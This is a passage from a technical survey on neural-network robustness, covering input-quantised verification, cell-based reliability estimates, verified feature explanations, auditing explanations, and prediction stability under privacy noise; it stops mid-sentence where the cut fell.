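A search over 8-bit images can be exact without any assumption about how the classifier behaves between grid points, because no stored image can contain a value between two neighbouring grey levels. However, the search has to move through the stored image one grey level at a time. DLV's steps in hidden layers don't correspond to grey levels, so pixels being discrete doesn't make those steps minimal.

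An exact search of a full ball is still impossible. At a radius of 8/255, each pixel can take up to 17 values, so the ball around an MNIST digit can contain up to 17^784, or about 10^965, images. If only one pixel may change, but to any value, a computer can check all 199,920 altered images. Changing two pixels gives about 20 billion altered images.

When a network has only a few inputs, its designers can guarantee that its output is constant within each grid cell. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, do this by adding a layer that rounds each input to one of a fixed set of values before the rest of the network receives it. The label can still change at the edge of a cell, so an input near an edge is δ-robust only if the neighbouring cells within δ of it have the same label.

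One test of this method used networks that recommend turns to prevent aircraft collisions. Rounding the networks' five inputs left 860,672 possible combinations, and running the larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds. One safety rule involved only 60 combinations, which took 0.002 seconds to check, compared with 171 seconds for a conventional verifier. If the check runs on the same software and hardware as the deployed network, rounding errors in the network's arithmetic can't invalidate the result.

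*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applied rounding to a simulation of whole encounters between aircraft. The attempted safety proof instead uncovered many cases in which the original system, without rounding, had near mid-air collisions. The method works for networks of any size or design, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. But the table grows quickly with the number of inputs. Even with only two values per pixel, a table for MNIST digits would have 2^784, or about 10^236, entries.

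## Failure-rate estimates built from small cells

A grid search for a safety proof fails if the label changes within even one cell, but a failure-rate estimate can tolerate such cells as long as inputs rarely fall in them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed such an estimate in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). It assumes that the true label is constant in each cell, but it measures the network's predictions there instead of assuming that they are constant too. The method works in principle, but the published estimates for images are unreliable.

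### Operational profiles

Reliability in software engineering is the probability that a program runs without failure for a given time under given conditions. It depends on the users, because a fault causes a failure only when someone enters an input that triggers it. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

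An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a program receives in use. The same classifier can have different failure rates for two customers with different profiles. Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability that the classifier misclassifies the next input drawn from the profile. They model this measure on the probability of failure on demand, which engineers use for systems that act only when called on, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system.

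### The weighted sum

Divide the input space into m cells. Let pᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the share of that cell that the network misclassifies. The failure rate is

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + p_mλ_m.

Here is an example with three cells:

| Cell | Probability of an input | Share misclassified | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
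| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |

The failure rate is 0.0236, or about one input in 42. Cell C receives a tenth of the inputs but accounts for 85% of the failures.

Suppose a tester runs the network on one random point in each cell and assumes that predictions are constant within cells. All the labels are right 79% of the time, and the estimated failure rate is then 0. Most of the remaining time, only the point in C is wrong, and the estimate is 0.1, more than four times too high. With 1,000 random points per cell and no such assumption, the tester would find about 200 errors in C, 10 in B and one in A, and the estimate would be close to the true value.

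The figure of 0.0236 applies only to inputs that are drawn at random. Every cell in the example contains some misclassified points, so an adversary who can move an input anywhere within its cell can make the network fail every time.

### True labels and predictions

The model requires the true label to be constant within each cell, so that a tester can score thousands of points there without labelling each one by hand. Zhao and colleagues justify this assumption with the r-separation that Yang and colleagues measured, and make the cells smaller than the estimated separation. They estimate the separation from the smallest distance between differently labelled examples. That distance can only shrink as more data arrive, so they recommend repeating the estimate during operation.

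They then draw random points from each cell and count how many predictions differ from the true label. They call the share of correct predictions the cell's astuteness, a term from Yang and colleagues. Robustness alone would not support a reliability claim, because a classifier that answers "dog" for every input is perfectly robust but unreliable.

This works for cells that contain labelled data. If a cell contains examples with different labels, the model conservatively counts the whole cell as misclassified. If a cell is empty, the model uses the network's most common prediction on random points from that cell as the "true" label. Zhao and colleagues justify this by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. That assumption guarantees that the most common prediction is correct when there are two classes, but not when there are ten, because a network that is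 right on 15% of a cell does better than guessing but may still predict a wrong class more often.

The vote also can't detect constant errors. If the network gives one wrong label throughout an empty cell, the vote treats that label as the true one, and the measured failure share is zero. The classifier that always outputs "dog" would get a perfect score in every empty cell. The assumption rules out such a classifier, but the procedure doesn't check whether the assumption holds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and suggest paying people to label regions where the network may do very badly.

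### Tests on points in a square

The main example comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge in which a network classifies points in the unit square. The smallest distance between differently labelled points was 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues used cells 0.004 wide, which gives a 250 × 250 grid. They also made two synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound, recalculated |
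|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | about 0.9% |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | about 1.6% |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | about 0.8% |

In the Siemens example, the weights raise the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The published upper bounds, which are meant to hold with 97.5% confidence, are almost the same as the estimates, apparently because of a calculation error. The stated formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the printed numbers match adding 1.96 times the variance. For the Siemens data, the variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.0088, not 0.0049. The last column of the table uses the stated formula.

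The model's estimates also disagree with the test error, which is a bigger problem. The model assumes that the dataset is a random sample from the operational profile. If so, the test error estimates the failure rate directly, without any cells, and the two numbers should roughly agree. But the test error is almost ten times the model's estimate on the sparse dataset and nearly four times the estimate on the Siemens data, and in both cases it is well above even the recalculated bound. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the networks are robust, but robustness doesn't explain it, because both numbers estimate the same network's failure rate on the same inputs.

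Voting in empty cells probably hides some errors. The estimated profile may also be too smooth. Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. For the Siemens data, they set the bump width to 0.2, 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimate can't follow sharp changes in how common inputs are. Such wide bumps also make the weights of neighbouring cells nearly identical, although the variance formula treats them as independent. Even the recalculated bounds may therefore be too low.

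### Extending the model to images

Images have far too many cells to test, so Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the model as follows:

1. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They use eight numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.
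2. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, which gives each image a weight.
3. They draw a random sample of the images and place an ℓ∞ ball around each one in pixel space, with a radius below the estimated r.
4. They estimate the share of each ball that the network misclassifies and take the weighted average.

When the misclassified share of the ball is too small for simple random sampling to measure, multilevel splitting can estimate it. It starts with random points in the ball, keeps roughly the tenth closest to being misclassified, generates new points at least that close, and repeats until it reaches misclassified points. Multiplying the shares kept at each step gives the final probability. For one CIFAR-10 image and an adversarially trained network, the result was about 2 × 10^−22.

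| Dataset and training | Ball radius | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.1 | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1 | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The MNIST results show that a low failure rate implies little about δ-robustness. An attack called DeepFool changed the ordinary network's predictions at an average distance of 0.198, so the network is not δ-robust at δ = 0.3 for at least a third of the images. Its estimated failure rate is still below 0.05%, because random noise rarely produces violations.

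These estimates depend heavily on the method. The original paper used cells in the compressed space and tested only the most probable ones. It reported failure rates of 3.7% for MNIST, from 170,000 cells, and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, from 23,000 cells. The second paper's MNIST estimate is 77 times lower, although the network seems to be the same one, since its training and test errors are identical in both papers.

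The weights in the extended version may explain part of this drop. If the images are a random sample from the profile, which is an assumption of the model, common kinds of image already appear more often, so giving them larger weights counts their frequency twice. In the three-cell example with equal-sized cells, this double counting would lower the estimate from 0.0236 to 0.0071. An unweighted average over the sampled images would be correct under that assumption, and Dong and colleagues found that it was much higher for MNIST.

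The main difficulty for CIFAR-10 is the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed within a ball, which means testing photographs with independent random noise of up to 25 grey levels on every pixel value. Real photographs rarely have this kind of noise and vary in other ways, such as lighting or camera angle. The 31.5% is therefore a failure rate for very noisy pictures and may differ greatly from the rate in use. Dong and colleagues agree that the distribution should reflect natural variation and needs a separate justification for each application.

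A verifier can replace sampling in principle. If it proves that the classifier labels some fraction of a cell correctly, the failure share is at most the remaining fraction. Both papers mistakenly set the failure share to the proved fraction. In high dimensions, the bound helps only if the proof covers the whole cell. For an MNIST image, a ball with 90% of the cell's radius fills about 10^−36 of its volume.

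### Robots and a medical tool

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six kinds of object, such as pipes and gas tanks. They compressed each camera image to eight numbers and used balls of radius 0.06. The resulting failure rate is an input to a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to calculate how failures of parts combine into an accident. In one branch, the network misclassifies an object, and the vehicle then navigates erratically and comes too close to the equipment it is inspecting.

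Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. But it made a wheeled robot's detector for five traffic signs less accurate, reducing its mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable overall.

The method is better supported for models with fewer inputs. For CORONET, a decision tree that predicts the severity of Covid-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs, the estimates agreed with those from 100,000 ordinary random samples. This supports the sampling method but doesn't test whether the assumed distribution matches real patients.

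### When the cells help

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with extra cases around each labelled image. These cases help find rare failures near those images. The profile can also come from unlabelled data, so a company could reweight old measurements for a new site without labelling everything again. But the extra cases can't replace new labelled images, because a thousand noisy copies of one photograph provide almost no information about other photographs.

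They list several open problems, including learning a profile from sparse high-dimensional data, finding true labels for empty cells and testing a representative sample of cells. Training data are often deliberately balanced between classes, so they don't match how often each class occurs in use. They doubt that any equally rigorous model has weaker assumptions, but a simpler method does for moderate failure rates. A tester can draw inputs from actual use, have people label them and count the classifier's errors. If 3,000 independent inputs produce no errors, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This method requires correct labels and a representative sample, but it doesn't require a constant true label in any cell or a model of noise. Its drawback is that showing a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many labels.

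### Successors for language models

Recent successors keep the weighted sum but replace the small balls with types of task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain from test results and weights that rate by the subdomain's expected use. It also allows a range of prior beliefs, so the result is a range of probabilities.

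Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading-comprehension tests. A user who sends nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time. A user with the reverse proportions would get them about 59% of the time.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also calculate the probability of completing n tasks in a row without a failure, which is (1 − λ)ⁿ if tasks fail independently at a known rate λ. At the three-cell example's failure rate of 0.0236, the probability for 100 tasks is about 9%. The independence assumption is reasonable if each task starts in a new session, but not for an agent whose earlier actions affect later ones.

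*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same approach to groups of language-model agents. It estimates each agent's failure probability for each kind of input, then combines these estimates according to how the agents work together and allows for uncertainty about the profile. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies how imperfect operational data affect such claims for classifiers in autonomous vehicles. It uses the prior belief that supports the claim least, out of all those an assessor could justify.

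All of these methods allow predictions to vary within a group. Zhao, who also led the work on the original cell model, argues that testing one version of an image or prompt can't establish the risk for its variants. In one study, changing only the format of the prompt changed a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao proposes describing how users vary a request and measuring how often the model succeeds across those variations. Two inputs would not count as the same request just because the distance between them is small. Zhao also warns against counting variation twice if the operational profile already includes it. Nobody has yet validated the complete proposal.

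### Safety standards

No published safety standard appears to accept a cell-based failure estimate as sufficient evidence. Dong and colleagues wrote that existing standards could not be applied to systems with learned components and were being revised. IEC 61508 is the most important general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The draft third edition of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), extends the scope to several classes of AI technology. Voting on the draft closed in May 2025, but the new edition was still unpublished in April 2026.

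BSI, the British standards body, opened a draft of the standard's first part for comment. For some of these classes, the draft also requires compliance with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on AI and functional safety. The comment period for that specification's examples of application closed in April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

Another ISO draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is closer to the cell method. It covers how to select and apply statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and its introduction describes these as a complement to formal methods. Guidance on measuring robustness does not settle what failure rate is acceptable. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing a system with the people who now do the same job, but for underwater inspection they expect a lack of data on how often human divers and remote operators fail.

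## Explanations computed from robustness checks

A verifier can also help explain why a classifier gave an input its label. The explanation is a set of features, such as pixels, that keep the label constant when they are fixed, even if all the others change slightly. Izza and Marques-Silva, who criticised robustness certification, recommended robustness tools for this purpose. But if the classifier is δ-robust at the input, the explanation contains no features, so the method is informative only at inputs where the classifier is not δ-robust.

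### Sufficient and minimal sets

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, call a set S of features sufficient at radius δ if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball around x with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set of features, meaning that removing any feature makes it insufficient. Minimality makes an explanation useful, because the set of all features is always sufficient, as fixing every feature leaves nothing to change.

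An older definition of an explanation has no radius and lets the features that are not fixed take any value. Suppose the label is 1 if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), the older definition requires fixing all three features to guarantee the label. If no feature may change by more than 1, fixing x₁ is enough. The older explanations are also much harder to compute, and methods for them could handle only about 20 ReLU units.

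### The deletion algorithm

Huang and Marques-Silva compute an explanation with one question to a verifier per feature:

1. Start with every feature in S.
2. Take one feature out of S. Ask the verifier whether the ball contains a counterexample, a point that agrees with x on the rest of S but has a different label.
3. If there is a counterexample, put the feature back. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had one turn.

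S is sufficient after every turn, because the algorithm leaves a feature out only if the verifier finds that the label is still constant. The final set is also minimal, because removing any of its features would allow a counterexample. The algorithm put each of these features back after finding that its removal allowed a counterexample, when S still contained every other feature in the final set. Fixing fewer features cannot rule out that counterexample.

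The verifier must let the user fix chosen features, report only real counterexamples, and find one whenever one exists. Huang and Marques-Silva call the last two properties soundness and completeness because they are thinking of a tool that searches for adversarial examples. For a tool that proves that predictions stay constant, the usual meaning of soundness is closer to what they call completeness.

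The algorithm was tested with the verifier Marabou on 45 networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. These networks have only five inputs, so an explanation took five robustness checks. An MNIST digit would take 784, and each check is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes.

### One input at three radii

Suppose the label is 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, and the input is (0.6, 0.6, 0.5). The third feature doesn't affect the label. The sum is 1.2, and each of the first two features can lower it by up to δ.

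| δ | Lowest sum, nothing fixed | Lowest sum, x₁ or x₂ fixed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | empty |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.05 | {1} or {2} |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | {1, 2} |

At δ = 0.15, the deletion algorithm first removes feature 1. The sum can't fall below 1.05, so feature 1 stays out. Removing feature 2 as well would let the sum fall to 0.90, so the algorithm keeps feature 2. It then removes feature 3, leaving {2} as the explanation. If the algorithm had started with feature 2, the explanation would have been {1}.

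With many features, the explanation can depend almost entirely on the order in which the deletion algorithm tests them. The linear classifier described earlier has 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and gives an input a score of 0.5. At δ = 0.006, each pixel that is free to move can lower the score by 0.00006, so up to 8,333 pixels can move without changing the label. Any set of 1,667 pixels is therefore a minimal explanation, and there are more than 10^1900 such sets. The algorithm returns the last 1,667 pixels it tests.

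### Empty explanations

At δ = 0.05 the classifier in the table is δ-robust at the input, so no feature has to stay fixed. The same is true of any classifier that is δ-robust at the input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, state that if the ball contains no adversarial example, the only abductive explanation is the empty set. So if the minimal explanation isn't empty, the ball must contain an adversarial example.

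An explanation can be empty even when the features are important. In the example, x₁ and x₂ completely determine the label, but neither appears in the explanation at δ = 0.05. The method identifies only the features that an adversary with a budget of δ must not be able to change, which is narrower than explaining why the classifier chose the label.

Improving a network's robustness therefore makes more of its explanations empty. For the best CIFAR-10 networks, explanations at δ = 8/255 could be empty for as many as 79% of correctly classified images. A user can choose a larger δ to get a non-empty explanation, but must then justify that choice, because the explanation depends on δ.

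Izza and Marques-Silva also compute contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values can be changed within the ball to change the label while the other features stay fixed. In the example, the contrastive explanation at δ = 0.15 is {1, 2}, because both features have to change. At δ = 0.25, {1} and {2} are each contrastive explanations. Every abductive explanation contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, so fixing its features prevents the label from changing within the ball. If the classifier is δ-robust at the input, there are no contrastive explanations.

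### Timeouts and false proofs

Verifiers often time out. Huang and Marques-Silva treat a timeout as a counterexample and put the feature back, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. If the verifier times out on feature 3 at δ = 0.15, the algorithm returns {2, 3}, although feature 3 never affects the label.

A false proof does more damage, because it can produce an explanation that isn't sufficient. Suppose the verifier wrongly reports that the label is constant when features 1 and 2 can both move by 0.15. The algorithm leaves both out of the explanation and goes on to feature 3. The verifier then correctly finds a counterexample, because features 1 and 2 can already change the label, so the algorithm keeps feature 3. The resulting explanation, {3}, contains only the irrelevant feature. Rounding errors in a verifier could cause this, and so could treating an attack's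 failure to find a counterexample as a proof.

Timeouts also make non-empty explanations harder to interpret. A non-empty explanation proves that the classifier is not δ-robust at the input if the verifier is complete, but an incomplete verifier may leave features in the explanation only because it couldn't show they were unnecessary.

### Larger networks

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) ran the usual search on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units, allowing the verifier 60 seconds per query. The average explanation for an MNIST digit contained 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours to compute. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every one of those pixels was included because a query timed out.

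They propose recording the undecided pixels separately and letting them move in all later questions. This gives the search for counterexamples more room, and it divides the pixels into three groups:

- pixels that can all move together without changing the label, according to a proof
- undecided pixels
- pixels for which the search found a counterexample when they moved together with pixels from the other two groups

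The table compares the two approaches, using averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

| ReLU units | Dataset and radius | Usual explanation | Time | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 248 pixels | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461 pixels | 150 min | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
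| 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 452 pixels | 239 min | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 731 pixels | 425 min | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

The counterexamples prove that these networks are not δ-robust at the images concerned, which the usual search couldn't show. A pixel with a counterexample may still be unnecessary, because the undecided pixels were moving too. The pixels with a counterexample are certain to be sufficient only when combined with the undecided ones. If the label stays constant when all the other pixels move, including the undecided ones, the pixels with a counterexample are a minimal explanation by themselves.

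The radii in the table are larger than the training radii, which were 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. At those smaller radii, many explanations would have been empty, because verifiers can prove that comparable networks are δ-robust for most test images.

The program FaVeX also speeds up the search. It tests large groups of pixels together and halves any group that fails, but switches to testing pixels one at a time once a single pixel has failed. It looks for counterexamples by starting from the most promising point of the previous search and varying only the new pixels. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLU units, it averaged 14 to 48 seconds per image, compared with 65 to 477 seconds for repeated halving alone. The explanations averaged 71 to 352 pixels.

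The order of the pixels had a large effect here too. For a network with 100 ReLU units that recognises traffic signs, explanations averaged 852 pixels with one published ordering method and 287 with the best method.

### Freeing many pixels at once

Features that each pass a robustness check separately cannot always be freed together. In the example at δ = 0.15, features 1 and 2 would each pass alone, but moving both changes the label. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids freeing too many features by adding up their effects.

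Their method first computes a linear bound on how far each wrong class's score can rise relative to the predicted class's. For each wrong class, the bound gives a limit on this rise and the most each pixel can add to it. Any set of pixels can change together if the total they can add stays within the limit for every wrong class. In the example, the limit is 0.2, features 1 and 2 can add 0.15 each, and feature 3 adds nothing. Feature 3 and one of the other two can therefore change together, which matches the deletion algorithm's result.

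Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard with several budgets, so FAME repeatedly adds the pixel that uses up the smallest share of its tightest budget. For deep networks, the bounds are too loose if every pixel can move. FAME therefore computes them for a limited number of moving pixels, frees the pixels it can, and recomputes the bounds with the freed pixels moving too. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to these bounds. An optional final step uses an exact verifier to remove any pixels that are still unnecessary.

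Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier tool that uses the exact verifier throughout. They tested small networks, with radii of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME with final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
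| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but its explanations are larger for the fully connected traffic-sign network. FAME's gain in speed is clearer. In three of the four rows, even FAME's unrefined sets are smaller than VeriX+'s minimal ones. This is possible because an input can have minimal explanations of very different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest.

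The averages cover only images at which the network is not robust, chosen from 100 per dataset. Robust images have empty explanations, so including them would have lowered the averages. The average sizes are therefore not comparable with those of De Palma and colleagues, who averaged over all of the first 100 test images for their small networks.

FAME also ran on a small residual network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the exact method ran out of time or memory. A single round freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The complete procedure, which adds a further step, reportedly freed an average of only 241, which would leave 783 pixels in the explanation. The added step can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images.

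The network was adversarially trained at the same radius, so it may well be δ-robust at many of these images. Where it is, the correct explanation is empty, and a list of several hundred pixels would result only from loose bounds.

### Auditing explanations without access to the model

Anyone with a network's weights can check an abductive explanation with a verifier, but people affected by a decision usually don't have the weights. For example, a company that screens job applications might publish an explanation with each decision but keep its model secret, and it has an incentive to make the explanations look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether an auditor could detect false explanations by collecting many decisions.

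In this model, an explanation of the decision on x consists of a region around x and a simple rule that is supposed to match the classifier there. For example, the rule may be constant in a box or linear in a ball. The rule's local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which it disagrees with the classifier, with inputs weighted by how often they occur. The auditor receives n random inputs with their labels and explanations, and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a threshold γ.

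To check a rule, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million, a million inputs will on average include one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can fail with probability at least 1/3 if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of two error tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The number of inputs needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with a number of inputs of about that order, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

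The lower bound has several conditions:

- The auditor can't choose the inputs and sees nothing else of the model.
- Both tolerances are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3, and λ is smaller than the square of the tolerance on the final estimate.
- At every point, at least one feature has a value that recurs with probability zero. A continuous measurement such as body weight satisfies this, but 8-bit images generally don't, because each pixel has only 256 possible values.
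- The result is a worst case. For every auditor there is some classifier and some set of explanations that defeat it, even if all the rules are constant and all the regions are boxes.

The regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with one label on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule in a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers a region with a probability of at most 3^(1−d), which is about 10^−47 for d = 100. They expect explanations of tabular data with few features to be easier to audit, because the regions can be larger.

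Photographs have the same problem, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that a CIFAR-10 test image is on average about 0.47 from the nearest training image, roughly 15 times 8/255. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around an image therefore usually contains no other image from the dataset. An abductive explanation is even harder to check from samples, because another image would also have to match the fixed pixels exactly.

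### A follow-up on constant rules

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, study constant rules in more detail. Each input has a neighbourhood, such as a ball, and the task is to estimate the average label in that neighbourhood from a random sample. If a rule predicts label 1 throughout a neighbourhood where 97% of inputs have that label, its local loss is 3%.

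They prove that this task is possible for every distribution of inputs exactly when two numbers are finite. Both concern sets of points in which no point lies in another's neighbourhood:

- α₁ is the size of the largest such set on which the possible classifiers can produce every combination of labels.
- α₂ is the size of the largest such set in which every point has a neighbour with the opposite label, for at least one possible classifier.

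The sample size needed grows roughly in proportion to α₁ + α₂, apart from logarithmic factors.

If the neighbourhoods are ℓ∞ balls of radius δ, a point that has a neighbour with the opposite label violates δ-robustness. For a single known classifier, α₂ is therefore the largest number of violations that are all more than δ apart. This number can be enormous even for a very simple classifier, such as one for MNIST-sized images that uses only the first pixel and switches labels at 0.5. At δ = 8/255, each of the other 783 pixels can take 32 values that are more than δ apart, so α₂ is at least 32^783, or about 10^1178. The matching lower bound on the sample size is again for the worst-case distribution, and photographs are far less spread out than these points.

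Bressan and colleagues also show that knowing the classifier doesn't always help. The average label in a neighbourhood depends on how often each input occurs there, which we can learn only from data. A proof that the label is constant throughout the neighbourhood avoids this problem, because the average is then the same for every distribution. Such a proof requires access to the model, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third-party auditor would need more access to it. The 2026 results don't cover linear rules, which Bressan and colleagues leave for future work.

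## Predictions on inputs noised for privacy

People can hide their data from whoever runs a classifier by adding random noise before sending it. The noise may change the prediction, and δ-robustness gives a lower bound on how often the prediction stays the same. This bound is useful for a record with a few sensitive numbers, but for a whole image it requires such weak noise that almost nothing is hidden.

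### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the noised data. A mechanism M, the random procedure that adds the noise, satisfies it at level ε if, for any inputs x₁ and x₂ and any output z,

Pr[M(x₁) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₂) = z].

A smaller ε means more privacy. An output can be at most 2.7 times as likely for one person's data as for another's at ε = 1, but up to 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. Qin and Bai (2026) note in *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* that nobody has to trust a central party with the raw data, but that the noise often makes the data much less useful.

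The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose magnitude exceeds t with probability e^(−t/b), where b is the scale of the noise. For a number between 0 and 1, b = 1/ε, where ε is the privacy level. Noising d numbers independently, each at level ε, weakens the overall guarantee to dε.

### From the noise to the prediction

In *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, Ye Zheng and Yidan Hu show that if a classifier is θ-robust at an input x, and the noise added to x stays within θ in every coordinate with probability p, then the prediction stays the same with probability at least p. They write θ for the radius because δ usually means a failure probability in privacy research.

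The first example is a classifier with one input, which gives label 1 between 0.2 and 0.8 and label 2 elsewhere. At x = 0.5, its robust radius is 0.3. Laplace noise with ε = 2 stays within 0.3 with probability 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. Raising this to 80% requires an ε of about 5.4. The piecewise mechanism (PM) usually returns a value from a short interval around x and otherwise one from the rest of the range. At ε = 2, it stays within 0.3 of x 85% of the time.

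With independent Laplace noise on d features, the probability that all of them stay within θ is

(1 − e^(−θ/b))^d.

For d = 10, θ = 0.3 and b = 0.05, this probability is 97.5%. Independence hardly matters here, because under any kind of dependence the probability is at least 1 − d·e^(−θ/b), which is also 97.5%. But b = 0.05 means ε = 20 for each feature and 200 for the whole record, which is very weak privacy.

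### Noise that nobody aims

The person adding the noise doesn't search for adversarial examples, so a network can violate θ-robustness at an image and still give that image the same label under nearly all the noise. This happened in Sutton and colleagues' tests with random perturbations.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.0%, but for 89.8% of the images it classified correctly, the network was also correct on at least 99 of 100 random points within a radius of about 8/255. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) argues that requiring a constant prediction at every point is often too strict for random inputs. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and Nguyen, 2018), an early method that instead certifies the probability that the prediction stays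 constant, improved on worst-case certificates by up to about 75%, at a confidence of at least 99.99%.

Zheng and Hu therefore replace the assumption of constant predictions with probabilistic robustness, which allows a small share of exceptions. Because their guarantee is already a probability, these exceptions weaken it only slightly. Probabilistic robustness also takes much less computation to test, and the tester only needs to run the classifier.

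The argument holds only if the noise distribution is chosen without regard to the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, trained a small model to find the most damaging noise distribution for a given classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, an undefended network kept the correct label on 97.2% of points with uniform noise and 95.1% with Laplace noise, but only 76.3% with the learned noise. A single learned distribution used for every image did slightly more damage, so noise doesn't have to be tailored to each image to be harmful. If every distribution were allowed, an opponent could put all the probability on one adversarial example, and the guarantee would again require full θ-robustness. A standard Laplace mechanism prevents this because its distribution is fixed in advance.

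### How many random points to test

To find a radius for an input x, Zheng and Hu choose a tolerance τ and an error probability ω, then proceed as follows:

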